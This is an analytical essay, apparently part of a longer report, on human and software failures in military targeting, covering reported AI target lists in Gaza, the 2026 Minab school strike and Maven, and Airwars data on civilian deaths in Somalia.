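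Such mistakes have continued in 2026, and not only at missile batteries. In March Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose crews all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while later reports summarised by Air Data News point to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American F-16 went down in the Middle East on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

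After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The repairs are worthwhile, but the Tornado and Super Hornet incidents also shared a problem that would cost less to fix. Both the Patriot and Gettysburg crews treated the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of an enemy, which it is only if the IFF equipment at both ends is working. The Patriot crew could not have known that the Tornado's had failed. Aboard Gettysburg, people had seen the IFF break down for weeks and could have told the next watch without any new software.

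## Approvals made in seconds: AI-generated target lists in Gaza

A Patriot crew may have less than a minute to decide because a missile is already on its way. An Israeli officer who approved targets in Gaza says he spent about 20 seconds on each man, and many such targets were at home with their families.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with a huge air campaign and used software to help find enough targets for it. The software served as decision support. People gave the orders to attack, and the dispute is over how much judgement they exercised. Much of the evidence comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israel-based publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that relies on six unnamed intelligence officers. The IDF rejects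 their account.

### Scores, lists and alerts

Press reports describe three systems. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack, Lavender rates people, and Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people already marked and alerts an officer when one of those people seems to be at home. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, places the Gospel and Lavender in target development, where they help build profiles that analysts examine before any strike.

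Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Engineers start with data on people the IDF already regards as militants. The program finds features these people share, then looks for the same features in the rest of the population. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave examples of features for a machine of this kind, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

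Human Rights Watch (2024) used a 2023 presentation by another officer of the unit to identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data mark some people as militants and leave everyone else unmarked. The program therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch believes the officer was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It knows less about the Gospel, but confirmed that the IDF uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? is said to do. It also warned that a phone is a poor proxy for a person in a war zone, where many change numbers and devices often, and that the usual ways of locating a phone are too imprecise for a strike on a particular house.

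### Where to set the threshold

Turning scores into a target list requires someone to choose a threshold. In the 2023 presentation, the officer said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold itself. A high threshold misses many fighters, while a low one puts many civilians on the list. The figures in this table are invented and assume a million adults, including 30,000 fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Civilians listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
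|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 15,000 | 485 | 3% |
| Middle | 24,000 | 6,000 | 2,910 | 11% |
| Low | 28,500 | 1,500 | 19,400 | 41% |

Even the low threshold lists only 2% of civilians, but they make up two-fifths of the list because civilians vastly outnumber fighters. Patriot crews faced the same base-rate problem. Each step down in the threshold also adds names that include a much higher share of civilians than the list as a whole. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 4,500 fighters and 16,490 civilians, so nearly four in five of the new names are civilians.

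One of the officers, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". If so, an error rate measured at one threshold is weak evidence of how often the IDF listed people wrongly at another.

### What the officers said

According to the officers, Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its names and found that 90% were right. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm, which an officer could do by listening to the target's voice, that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

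The three best-known figures in the investigation come from different sources. Four officers said about 37,000 people were marked, a number B. described as a peak that changed with the threshold. The 20 seconds is B.'s account of his own practice. The 10% error rate comes from the army's internal check, as the officers recall it. Later writers have sometimes presented these figures as firmer than they are. For example, Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, treats the peak as a minimum when she writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that Lavender produced "at least" 37,000 recommendations in six weeks.

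The 90% figure measured whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, not whether they were lawful targets. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers, whom the law of war generally protects. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included such workers under a loose use of "Hamas operative". If so, the program would have learned to select similar people, and a higher threshold would not have corrected that. The share of the list who were unlawful targets could therefore have been well above 10%. None of the officers gave an error rate for the older, manual method, so their testimony does not show whether Lavender made more mistakes per name than analysts did.

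### 206 hours

If officers spent 20 seconds checking each of the 37,000 people on the list, the checks took about 206 hours in total. One person working eight hours a day could do that in 26 days. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list.

Neither figure is a count of deaths. The officers disagree about how long the army used the list for mass strikes. One said the heavy bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said tens of thousands of Lavender's names went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If the first officer is right, mass strikes on junior militants ended about when the army began adopting the lists automatically.

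A 20-second check can establish that the person using a phone sounds male, so it will catch the error if a woman is carrying a militant's phone, but not if his brother or son is. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a relative or some other man. Other officers mentioned errors involving militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. To find those errors, an officer needs information that even ten minutes looking at the same screen would not provide: who has the phone now, what he does, and which pieces of intelligence produced his score.

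B. had the authority to refuse and presumably the training to do more, but he lacked the information, and the procedure did not require him to look for it. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Sixty checks take 20 minutes, so they can't have filled his shift, though he also had other work, such as estimating civilian deaths.

Automation bias probably played some part, since B. said that officers came to rely on the system after finding it was usually right. But the officers also said they knew that some of the names were wrong, and that their superiors had deliberately accepted the error rate for junior targets. B. partly defended this policy. Like everyone around him, he had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument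 against relying on the judgement of angry people, but it does not explain why a calmer analyst could not have checked the names.

### The military's account

The IDF denies that the systems work this way. In a statement to Abraham, it denied having a kill list and called the systems "auxiliary tools". In IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed there is never enough to make someone a target. It says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and that the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion.

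According to the IDF, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a separate operational commander decides whether to attack after considering legal advice and other information. The IDF says each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. It also argues that better access to information makes analysts more precise and less prone to error.

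The IDF's account and the officers' accounts are partly compatible. B. agreed that a further examination of civilian harm followed his check, so the 20 seconds covers only one step of the process. A database of suspects can also be used to compile a list of targets. Where the accounts still conflict, the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be true, in which case the IDF's rules were sound but officers had stopped following them, with their commanders' approval.

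### What later evidence settled

The best corroborated claims concern civilian casualties. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, summarised a December 2024 New York Times investigation based on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources, over 25 of whom had helped approve strikes. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, senior commanders authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, including strikes on low-level militants. GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault* explains that the order let the military attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. In earlier campaigns, most strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths, and the limit was rarely ten or more. The IDF confirmed that its rules had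 changed but said they remained lawful.

The same investigation supports parts of both accounts of the software. It describes Lavender as a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the IDF's version, but six officers said such databases were sometimes out of date. The army had used up its pre-war list of targets within days and turned to AI to find more. A Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald also reports that AI refilled the list quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a break, and that senior officers had argued for years about the quality of the intelligence it produced. The IDF replied that the tools had "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post.

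That may be true of each strike even if the campaign as a whole kills more civilians. If better intelligence halves the civilian deaths per strike and faster intelligence triples the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the IDF used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. There is therefore no reliable way to tell how many of the people killed in Gaza were on a software-generated list or lived with someone who was.

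Newer testimony has added witnesses without ending the dispute. In September 2026 Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released a documentary called *NAZA*, after the Hebrew acronym the army uses for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present the film as evidence, from those responsible, that the killing of civilians was calculated. According to NAZA Documentary (2026), a website about the film, it features 24 intelligence officers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that Israel condemned the film before almost anyone had seen it. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, contends that it misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than the earlier six,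 but the same journalist found both groups, so the film is not independent confirmation in the way that the New York Times investigation is.

### A pace that people chose

An analyst establishing whether a man belongs to Hamas has no deadline comparable to that of a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile or a president responding to a nuclear attack. Finding out whether he is at home tonight is more urgent, but even then the officers describe hours that nobody used to check again. One told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building.

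The military's case for haste is strongest for the first days. A senior officer told the New York Times that Israel believed its existence was at stake, with attackers still inside the country and Hezbollah possibly about to invade from Lebanon, and that it had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly. A state in that position may reasonably accept more risk than usual. But the argument weakens as the emergency passes, and the officers said the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale only after two weeks.

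There is also evidence that leaders wanted a larger number of targets for its own sake. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts an exchange first published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then commander of the armed forces, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army had not approved that many, and Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, or nearly 430 a day.

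The pressure reached people well below the cabinet. B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this had been a serious decision for someone of his rank. The demand for strikes in Gaza determined how many people the army needed to list, and so how long anyone could spend on each, whereas the number of decisions an air defence crew must make depends on the number of incoming objects.

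### Slower checks, shorter lists or fewer permitted deaths

Slower approval would have reduced harm partly by limiting the number of strikes, even if the analysts never rejected anyone. At 20 seconds a name, 100 analysts could clear a list of 37,000 in about two hours. At an hour a name, working eight hours a day, they would need 46 days and would have cleared only 11,200 names in the first two weeks. The army could have shortened this delay by hiring more analysts or ordering them to work faster.

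Shorter lists and stricter thresholds work more directly. In earlier wars, the officers said, the only people the army bombed in their homes were senior commanders, a few dozen people whom staff could investigate individually. Once the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home, it needed software, Lavender, to find them. A stricter threshold would have removed civilians from the list faster than fighters if the training data were sound.

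None of these measures would have dealt with the largest source of civilian deaths the officers describe, which was the families of correctly identified targets. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the air force strikes 100 such houses, kills everyone in them, and has the wrong man in ten. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, consisting of 1,000 members of the households and the ten men. Perfect identification would cancel ten strikes and save 110 people, or about 11%. If *e* is the share of targets who are wrong and *c* is the number of other civilians in each house, perfect identification prevents this share of the civilian deaths:

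*e*(*c* + 1) ÷ (*c* + *e*)

If every target lives alone, *c* is zero and perfect identification prevents every civilian death. As households grow, the share of deaths it prevents falls towards *e*, here 10%. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike, by contrast, would forbid all 100 attacks. B. recalled that attacking became very hard when the limit temporarily fell from 15 to five, because his team could not bomb a house with the whole family in it.

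These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern in the real casualties is similar. Abraham cites UN figures that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Commanders also chose to attack men at home. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets because precise ones were too valuable.

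A lower limit helps only if the count of civilians is right. The officers said software estimated the count by reducing the number of people who had lived in a house before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house of ten counted as five. But a family usually leaves or stays together, and displaced relatives may have moved in, so a full house of ten could pass even a limit of five. Officers no longer watched houses to check. After strikes on junior targets, the army did not find out whom it had killed, so it could not learn how wrong its estimates were.

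The IDF denies that it applied any fixed allowance and says it weighs each strike individually. An order that lets officers approve up to 20 civilian deaths is compatible with that if they treat 20 as a ceiling and still judge each strike below it, but the officers say they treated it as permission. An order of 8 October was similarly ambiguous. It capped the number of civilians whom strikes could endanger at 500 a day, and commanders lifted it two days later. IDF sources called it a precaution, while Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US military academy at West Point, thought officers might have read it as a quota.

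The software and the permissive rules multiplied each other's effects. Under a high limit on civilian deaths, strikes on a few dozen commanders would have killed far fewer people than strikes on thousands of junior militants, and a long target list under the earlier limits would have led to few strikes on family homes. It is uncertain whether the government would have accepted a smaller campaign without the software. Netanyahu's reply to Halevi suggests he might have demanded bombing without targets.

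### Human control over software that only recommends

Proposed treaties on autonomous weapons would not cover these systems, because a person decides on each attack. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for such a treaty, accepts that distinction but thinks the Gaza tools create similar problems, because users cannot check how the tools reach their results and tend to trust them too much. The organisation's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) covers its work on both autonomous weapons and these tools. Andersin's Lieber Institute article suggests that militaries may need to limit the role of decision-support systems where civilians are present, and to make decisions more slowly.

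If governments extended meaningful human control to decision support, the Gaza evidence indicates that they would have to require analysts to have evidence about a person beyond the score. A named officer would have to set the threshold and retest the error rate whenever the threshold changed. Someone would have to confirm that the target was there and check who was with him shortly before the strike, and investigate afterwards who had died. Rules like these could also apply to other targeting software, such as the American system Maven.

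Rules on military AI could apply whenever a program proposes a particular person or building as a target. This would address the objection armed forces will raise, that nearly all modern targeting involves software and nobody can sensibly regulate every map and database. A harder objection is that the IDF's written procedures already require independent verification and individual assessment. Another rule requiring the same things would add little unless someone outside the chain of command could inspect the records, including how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

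Even strict verification would not stop an officer from attacking if he has identified the right man, knows that ten relatives are in the house and has the authority to kill them. That officer may be in full control of the attack. Only a lower limit on civilian deaths, or a commander who refuses to kill as many civilians as the limit allows, would protect the family.

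## A strike people approved: the school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American target files still described the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed services, though it had been a separate school for about ten years. People had compiled and reviewed those files over many years, and people approved the attack, whereas in Gaza software had put names on a list that officers barely checked. Software mattered later in the Minab case, when military staff used a program called the Maven Smart System to prepare strikes on more than 1,000 targets in a day.

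### The building and the dead

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, adds that the watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. A week after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported the wall and the street entrance. The school had also been online for years, as the title of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates.

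Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building. Three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Erfan (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports two missiles instead of three.

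Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182. Bloomberg reported more than 150, at least 123 of them children. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported at least 156, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at 165 or more in March. Iranian state media reported at least 175 around the same time, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). State media later reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* for CNN.

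President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, traces this claim to an early intelligence assessment that officials dropped almost immediately. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

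### An entry that nobody corrected

Just Security places the failure in target development, the second of the six steps in the American targeting cycle. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies commanders with data on foreign military sites, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to draw up coordinates without checking it against current images. The exact label is still unclear. One of the Washington Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot nearby.

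The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the official target database, MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Outdated data was a problem before military AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an old map.

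A database entry records what was true on the day someone last looked, and it doesn't become any fainter with age. Suppose, for illustration, that one fixed military site in 1,000 passes into civilian use each year. After *t* years without a fresh look, the share of wrong entries is

1 − 0.999ᵗ

which comes to about 1% after ten years. In a list of 1,000 targets, ten would be wrong, and they would look like the other 990 to anyone reading the list.

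The analysts who reviewed the site were the first people who could have stopped the strike. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. The Decoder also reports several reviews, none of which led anyone to change the database. The reviewers may have confirmed only that the entry was complete and properly coded, without looking at the building.

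One analyst did notice the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. In his letter, Kaine asks why the Pentagon ignored the analyst's concerns, whereas in the press accounts nobody with power over the target list ever received them. If a supervisor read the note and dismissed it, the remedy is to deal with the supervisor. If it sat in the wrong system, the people at fault are the managers who left two intelligence tools unconnected to the list that determines what the military bombs. The analyst might also have telephoned someone, and Kaine sensibly asks what formal procedure existed for raising a concern.

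Schools also belong on no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as hospitals, churches and mosques. Madhani, Frankel and colleagues (2026) report in *Clarification*, a note correcting an earlier AP story, that a Pentagon office had been discussing how to update out-of-date lists. An up-to-date list could have revealed the error independently of the target database.

Erfan reports that, on Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten to one, and no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If a basic check of one target takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or a little over six working days for a team of ten and more than two months for one person. The old team could have gone through the list, though nobody can know whether it would have caught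 this target.

### Warnings and a deadline

Commanders had a later chance to catch the outdated intelligence, but CNN reported in July that senior officers had bypassed warnings about its age. Common Dreams describes these warnings as messages that the officers themselves received. The fullest summary is a Chinese-language report by 袁 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Both MIDB and MARS showed that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Shortly before the war and for weeks afterwards, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for more targets. Analysts could not update everything, so they began with "high-level" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most immediate danger to American forces. Many lower-level entries were still out of date when the bombing started.

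This order of work was reasonable for analysts short of time, but it doesn't explain why commanders attacked the targets the analysts hadn't reached. The strike in Minab could have waited a week because the building wasn't going to move, and any commander in the approval chain could have held back targets with an outstanding warning. There may have been a military case for hitting the naval base before its crews dispersed, but even then one recent photograph would have been enough to distinguish the base from the school. CNN's sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency".

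The military also had a procedure for checking targets, called target vetting, which reviews the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder describes it as optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone at CENTCOM asked for it. Just Security reads American doctrine as requiring current data and forbidding officers from accepting a database's label without checking it. If both descriptions are right, the procedure for meeting these requirements is optional.

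Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer who receives a file describing a naval facility can confirm that such facilities are lawful targets and will find nothing wrong. The lawyer would have had to ask how old the file was to catch the error.

### What Maven did

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to train software to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests over the work, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's part of the programme, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest and rank targets, and help choose munitions and calculate fuel. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, search and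 summarise documents for it. Albergotti (2026) writes in Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the system condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day. The monthly average, about 430 a day, is almost exactly the rate that the Israeli army reported for its first month in Gaza. These figures show how much checking the campaign called for at a time when CENTCOM had one civilian-harm specialist. They don't measure how long anyone spent checking, since staff had prepared many of the targets in advance.

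Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Automation bias usually involves accepting a machine's wrong answer, but here people seem to have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the intelligence was sound. Their trainers could have prevented this misunderstanding by explaining what Maven didn't check, much as the Army could have told Patriot crews how often their computers misclassified aircraft.

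Just Security raises another possibility, that Maven took in the DIA's old label and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a ten-year-old label beside this morning's radar data may well assume the label is recent too.

### After the first missile

There is little evidence that anyone could have intervened once the missiles were on their way. Just Security calls on investigators to establish whether officers knew the result of the first hit before the others followed, or whether they had programmed all the missiles in advance. Someone watching might have seen children or parents and could perhaps have stopped the next launch, but if nobody was watching, approving the first missile also meant approving the rest.

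Assessment, the last step of the cycle, could have protected people near other outdated targets, though it could not help the children in Minab. Cohen describes three stages of review. Within a week, the first two had shown that the United States hit the school. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, and sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, allowing only a handful of officers to see them. An American official replied that the Pentagon's separate inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage.

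That inquiry may well be the better way to assign blame, but commanders were still bombing Iran and needed to know quickly which other entries had the same fault. A source told Cohen that the two reviews could have run at the same time.

### Four accounts of the mistake

Reports of what went wrong have changed since March, partly because different people were talking.

| Account | Where it puts the fault | Whose account it is |
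|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, Semafor, March | Analysts who missed changes in satellite images and public information | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| Cohen, CNN, July | Senior commanders who bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources |
| Bloomberg, September, summarised by Erfan | Old intelligence, staff cuts, and reliance on AI under time pressure | Officials involved in the unpublished inquiry |
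| Palantir, in reply to Bloomberg | Not its software | The company itself |

Later evidence supports Semafor's account of where the error began. The wrong label was years old, and the 2019 note shows that the site was already in American files well before the war. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a preliminary finding that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but it also quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime". Both can be true if Maven picked an old entry for the first day's strikes. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Albergotti's sources, however, said the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is a known, fixed site.

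Semafor's account is weaker on what happened just before the strike. Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If CNN's sources are right, officers had a very good reason to doubt it, because their own databases contained warnings to check. Semafor published in March, before CNN reported the warnings. Its argument clears the software of the original mistake but doesn't show that the speed the software made possible was harmless.

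The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are harder to fit together. In one, commanders bypassed warnings, while in the other, staff relied on Maven for a warning it didn't give. Perhaps Maven had a design fault and didn't show warnings that the databases displayed, so senior officers had seen them but the people assembling strikes had not. Or perhaps it was a failure of command, and the warnings covered so many Iranian targets that nobody treated them as information about any single one.

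The inquiry's findings could show which it was. The investigating general submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM kept it for further examination. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon still hadn't published it. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but in the text AI is one of several causes. Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault, though it is probably right on the narrow point that nobody has shown a malfunction. However, a program can work as its designers intended and still give its users a false idea of what somebody has checked.

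### The duty to verify

The rule on precautions requires as much checking as is feasible given the time, resources and circumstances. A crew under fire can check less than a staff planning to bomb a fixed building whose courtyard appears in commercial satellite images. Just Security concludes that using data many years old for such a target is hard to reconcile with the rule, and that failing to verify is a separate violation from hitting a school.

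American policy treats the duty of distinction as satisfied if an attacker reasonably believes in good faith that the target is lawful, because commanders can act only on what they know at the time. An honest but careless belief doesn't make the attack lawful, though it may reduce the blame. For a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the attacker must have acted with intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough. The United States is not a party to that treaty, so Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it.

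These conclusions date from March, when nobody in the chain of command appeared to have known of a problem. The warnings that CNN reported in July would change some of them. A belief is hard to call reasonable if it rests on a file that carries an instruction to check it first. An officer who bypasses that warning for convenience also has not shown that checking was not feasible. Dereliction becomes easier to prove against senior people too. In March the most likely defendant was whoever had failed to update the data, perhaps an analyst several ranks down. If commanders received messages about the data and approved the strikes regardless, the messages are evidence that they knew what their duty required.

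A war crime would still be hard to establish. According to Just Security, commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for a systemic failure unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The reported messages described the intelligence as old but did not identify a particular building as a school. The 2019 note was specific, but it apparently never reached the commanders. A prosecutor would need evidence that some commander had both pieces of information, or that the warning about Minab contained more than the press has reported.

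The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, as Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also found that the missile was aimed at the school, which rules out a stray weapon meant for the base next door. That finding doesn't by itself show that the people who chose the target knew it was a school, because they could have mistaken it for something else, such as a factory.

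### Using AI to check people

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and is meant to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested a similar cross-check against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing anything it found. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative for agentic AI, meaning programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves.

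Under these proposals, software would check for people's errors, the reverse of what human control usually implies. That makes sense for a mistake like the one in Minab, because finding the school took no moral judgement or secret intelligence. Albergotti notes that it turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings, and a program can run such a search for every target on a list. Software could also do some of the work left undone by a shortage of targeting staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

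If the program catches eight of the ten wrong targets on the earlier list of 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, it raises about 58 flags. At half an hour each, people can examine them all in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. This would prevent most of the wrong strikes. But about 86% of the flags are false alarms, so officers in a hurry will soon be tempted to dismiss them. The two mistakes the program misses may also get less attention than before, because the list has passed a check.

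Checking against independent sources matters more than having sophisticated software. A program that compares one military database with another will find nothing if both contain the same outdated label. It has to check recent images, maps and public records, but some protected places will leave few traces in any of them, such as a clinic that moved into a disused barracks last month and has no website.

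The larger problem is that, if CNN's sources are right, the military already had automatic warnings in February and commanders overrode them. They could dismiss another warning just as easily. A stronger rule would take a flagged or outdated target off the list until a named person had compared it with a recent image and recorded the result. Commanders would object that this could delay an urgent strike, which is a reasonable concern when a missile launcher is about to fire. An exception for immediate threats would address that concern, and it would not cover a walled building that had stood in the same place for decades.

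Shanahan accepted no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also warned that people may rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short their own review. CENTCOM staff apparently trusted Maven to flag old data before it had a function to do so. Maven now has that function, and staff will need to know how often it fails.

### Does AI make targeting more accurate?

Supporters of military AI often argue that it will reduce civilian deaths. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which have terrible accidents but fewer of them than human drivers. That comparison requires figures on how often targeting with and without AI kills the wrong people, and very few exist.

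Shabibi's study for Airwars, published in November 2026, tries to supply some from Maven's early years. It opens with a case from the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and two friends travelling with him died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Whoever the men were, the software had correctly detected a vehicle. But a program can get much better at recognising vehicles without getting better at identifying who is in them.

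The study's figures come from Somalia, where Maven arrived at an American special forces base in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. The study compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, and dividing deaths by strikes gives the deaths per strike.

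| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

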